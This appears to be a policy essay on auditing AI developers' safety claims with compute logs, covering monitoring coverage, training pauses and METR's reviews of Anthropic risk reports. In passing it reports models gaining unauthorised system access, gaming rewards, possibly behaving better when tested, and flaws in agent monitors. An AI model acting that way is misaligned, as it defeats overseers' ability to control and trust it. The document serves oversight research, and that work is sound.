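The date of a model's internal release is useful even to a reviewer who never sees the full log. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the day a model became available to most employees as one of the most useful dates in METR's study of Anthropic. This date let METR place a model that Anthropic never released publicly on the same timeline as the public ones.

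A registry can also show whether tests came before internal deployment. If a company tests a model from 3 to 9 June and says that staff got access afterwards, the usage log should show only the testers' requests through 9 June. If forty other engineers were using the model on 5 June, the claim is false.

The company might also have tested one copy of the model, trained it for another week and given staff the later copy. The dates would look right, but the fingerprints of the two copies would differ. The people who assess the risk should judge whether the extra week of training matters, and they can do so only if they know about it.

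Incomplete records can undermine an investigation too. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company came across the set in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

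A registry could have provided a list of test runs to check the first search against. But it might not have identified the dangerous ones, because the tests ran in an outside partner's environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's usage log would show the partner's requests but not the partner's network settings.

These are the main claims that a registry can help to check:

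| Claim | Log evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| We assessed every model in scope | Models that staff used before the cutoff date, compared with those in the report | Whether the rule for scope leaves out a dangerous model |
| We tested the model before internal deployment | Test dates, first staff request and matching fingerprints | Whether the tests could detect the danger |
| We paused training | No jobs of the stated kind between the stated dates | Unlisted chips, mislabelled jobs and the reason for the pause |
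| We monitored all internal use | Every internal request or agent session has a monitoring entry | Whether the monitor would notice misbehaviour |
| AI did a stated share of our research | Jobs that agents launched and tokens they used | Who had the ideas and made the decisions |

The last claim is the hardest to check with compute records. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research work is based on counting tasks, so adding up chip-hours would not reproduce it. An agent might launch a thousand jobs to carry out one researcher's idea, or suggest an idea that the researcher tests with a single job. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together because none tracks automation perfectly. For example, they would be more concerned if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

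### How much internal use the monitors cover

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic made different claims about monitoring. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all use with tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents.

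An auditor can test OpenAI's claim by looking for a single exception. Anthropic's claim is more cautious and harder to test, because "most" could mean 51% or 99%, and could refer to sessions, tokens or kinds of use. A company with a registry could give the percentage and list what remained unmonitored. The exceptions matter because a few agents with access to model weights could be more dangerous than thousands that only summarise documents. Anthropic's August report disclosed one such exception, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists as unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

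Regular checks can also shorten lapses. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a misuse classifier, which it had not noticed earlier. If a classifier stops running on some requests, a monthly search for requests with no matching classifier entry should reveal the problem within weeks. The search would not catch a classifier that runs on every request but fails to recognise harmful ones, because the log would look normal.

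Full coverage is therefore only part of good monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this. An agent might have exploited such a flaw even though every one of its actions had a monitoring entry.

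### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. Earlier, just after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it had stopped research-cluster jobs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. Some of those jobs soon resumed under stricter controls.

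To see how an auditor might check such a pause, take the invented company with Clusters A and B, which together supply 33.6 million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks. Suppose its logs show this:

| Millions of H100-equivalent hours | Two weeks before | Two-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | 6 | 0 |
| Other reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 |
| Other research | 12 | 13 |
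| Serving customers | 11 | 13 |
| Idle | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The company's claim is true, since the first row falls to zero. But total reinforcement learning fell only from 8 million hours to 5 million, and research as a whole fell by 10%. Whether this counts as slowing down depends on what the other jobs did. The company used the time as promised if those jobs tested safeguards, but the pause may not have delayed it much if they developed training methods for the paused models.

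The auditor should use lineage records to check the first row, because the company could stop a job called "release model" and continue the same work under another name. Any job that started from a model intended for release and produced a further-trained copy would break the pause. The company also has to define "intended for release" before the pause begins. Otherwise it could reclassify a model as experimental and keep training it.

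A hold on a planned run is harder to confirm, because a run that never starts leaves no job in the scheduler log. The company could record the plan beforehand, including the starting model, number of chips and expected compute, and give a fingerprint of that record to an outside party. The auditor could then look for that run, or for several smaller runs that add up to it.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built real-time monitoring. An environment is a set of tasks, with the tools and scoring a model needs to practise them. The company had previously argued that there was no immediate need to pause over advancing capabilities as long as it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The two statements can both be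 true, because Anthropic did not stop all training. Anthropic gave no exact dates for the pause, but a registry could supply them.

Chip-hours alone might not show this pause. One training job can draw on hundreds of environments, so a company could remove the riskiest ones and keep every chip busy with the rest. The auditor would need a record of which environments each job used and a list of the higher-risk ones that was finalized before the pause.

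Two earlier actions at Anthropic would leave clearer traces. In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. A lineage record would show a three-day branch that stops, with training resuming from an earlier copy. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. The evidence of the freeze would be in the environments' fingerprints, because no training job should have used an unapproved new version. The scheduler log could show normal activity, since the freeze did not pause training.

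The freeze also shows that compute records leave out a lot. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could game, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings. A registry could record each approval, but an auditor would have to inspect the environment to find out whether the approval was justified.

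### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. That inference uses much less compute than the company as a whole.

In the invented company's reinforcement learning stage, generating the attempts took 10²⁴ FLOP and learning from them took 1.5 × 10²⁴. Only generating the attempts is inference, so if monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, it would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of the stage's compute. At the same rate, monitoring 6 million H100-equivalent hours of inference across both clusters in a month would take 1.2 million hours, less than 2% of total capacity.

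The ratio gives an auditor a rough test of coverage. If the company logged only 600,000 hours of monitoring, the monitors may have used less compute than expected or missed half the work. The compute OpenAI uses for monitoring varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, so the auditor should compare similar jobs and then look for any with no monitor.

Some of the monitoring may not have its own log entry. OpenAI's system starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token it produces, and sends suspicious cases to larger models, which investigate them. The detectors probably run on the same chips as the model they monitor, so their compute would appear in the scheduler log as part of the model server's. The company would need to measure the detectors' compute separately, as it does when dividing a server's compute between customers and staff.

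Auditors could also use logs to check how people respond to alerts. When an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could compare the time of each alert with the time the job stopped. If a job ran for three hours after an unresolved alert, the company did not follow its rule, even if the monitor worked well.

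### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's 2026 reviews show which doubts remain after a knowledgeable outsider reads a risk report. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other non-public material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it thought the model might have behaved better because the model detected that it was being tested, and it found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

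Compute logs could show how widely people used the model during those weeks, which would help a reader judge how reassuring the lack of incidents is. The logs could not show whether the model recognised a test.

In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. METR again accepted that the risk was very low, but because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic had surveyed staff about the model's abilities and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected to the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

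A registry could record some of what staff had to guess, such as how often agents launched experiments and how much compute those experiments used, but it would not show whether the agents could replace researchers.

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered the August report's section on misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A public table of monitoring coverage, drawn from the logs, could have narrowed this gap between the two versions if the monitors had not read the relevant transcripts, but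 not if they had read them and missed the problem.

Withheld material mattered again in November, when METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

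In the larger study it published the same day, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and a registry could support that conclusion directly. Tadepalli thinks the compute used for experiments explains much of the speed-up, and a registry could also show how much was used. It could not show how well the benchmarks reflect real research.

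METR had planned to check one claim about compute, which was how Anthropic divided it between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The study therefore provided no outside check of the 6% safety share that Anthropic published in September. That is disappointing, because the figure is easier to audit than most of what METR did examine, and Anthropic had said that outside evaluators would monitor metrics of this kind.

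### Are risk claims ready for an audit?

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argued in September that talk of verifying and auditing safety claims puts "the cart before the horse", because companies' claims about risk are too imprecise to check. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. She also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

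The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report illustrates the problem. It makes eight numbered claims, so it is more structured than Cotra's criticism might suggest. But the claims include "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". An auditor could criticise the reasoning, as METR did, but no single observation would prove either claim false.

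Cotra would put more effort into producing evidence. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and readers could judge whether the evaluators did a good job. With a private audit that ends in a pass or fail, outsiders would find it hard to tell a lenient evaluator from a careful one.

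Claims about compute, though, are among the few in this field that are already precise enough to audit. If a company falsely reported that it ran no reinforcement learning on models intended for release from 1 to 14 August, an auditor with the logs would have a good chance of finding out. Waiting for a science of misalignment before checking such claims would waste time.

If auditors start with the claims that are easy to check and go no further, a company could publish a clean compute audit next to a weak argument that its model is safe, and readers might trust both. The auditor should state which claims in the risk report the audit covered and list the important ones it did not.

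Compute records can also help with the work Cotra wants. A researcher studying whether monitors keep up with agents needs to know how many agents ran and which had monitors. Publishing those numbers, along with how they were produced, would let outsiders interpret the evidence themselves.

### Where to publish compute claims

A company can put its compute figures in a risk report, in the framework that California's SB 53 requires, or in a financial filing. Dean and Larsen recommend starting with the SB 53 framework and moving the figures as soon as possible to documents where false figures carry real liability, such as financial disclosures or reports required by a strong regulation.

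A risk report is the best place to explain the figures. It has room for the counting rules, the exceptions and the auditor's findings, and readers can compare the compute claims with the safety argument they support. But Anthropic's first two reports came about six months apart, so readers could be looking at old figures. The company also decides much of what goes into the report.

Publishing in the SB 53 framework would carry more legal weight, because California can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that promised there to publish its compute allocation every month would risk a fine if it stopped. But the framework is a poor place for the monthly figures, because it describes procedures and the company would have to keep amending it. A better arrangement would put the promise and the counting rules in the framework and the figures in a separate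 regular disclosure.

The choice of document matters at Anthropic, which has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) called the compliance framework weaker and said it contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A promise about compute in the scaling policy alone might therefore lack the legal force that Dean and Larsen want.

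False statements in financial filings carry the most serious penalties, because investors can sue and regulators can punish the company. Quarterly reports would also be more frequent than Anthropic's risk reports have been. But the law mainly covers errors that would matter to an investor. If a company reported that safety took 6% of its research compute and the true share was 4%, the error could matter to a safety regulator but barely affect the share price. Lawyers may also replace a precise figure with a vague one to avoid lawsuits, and companies that do not sell securities to the public may not have to make such filings.

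For now, a company could put the rules in its SB 53 framework, publish figures every month and explain them in its risk report. If it files financial reports, it should include the same totals there, so that it cannot give investors and safety researchers different accounts of its compute. A law that required monthly disclosure and punished false figures directly would be better still, because nobody would have to show that the figures had misled an investor.
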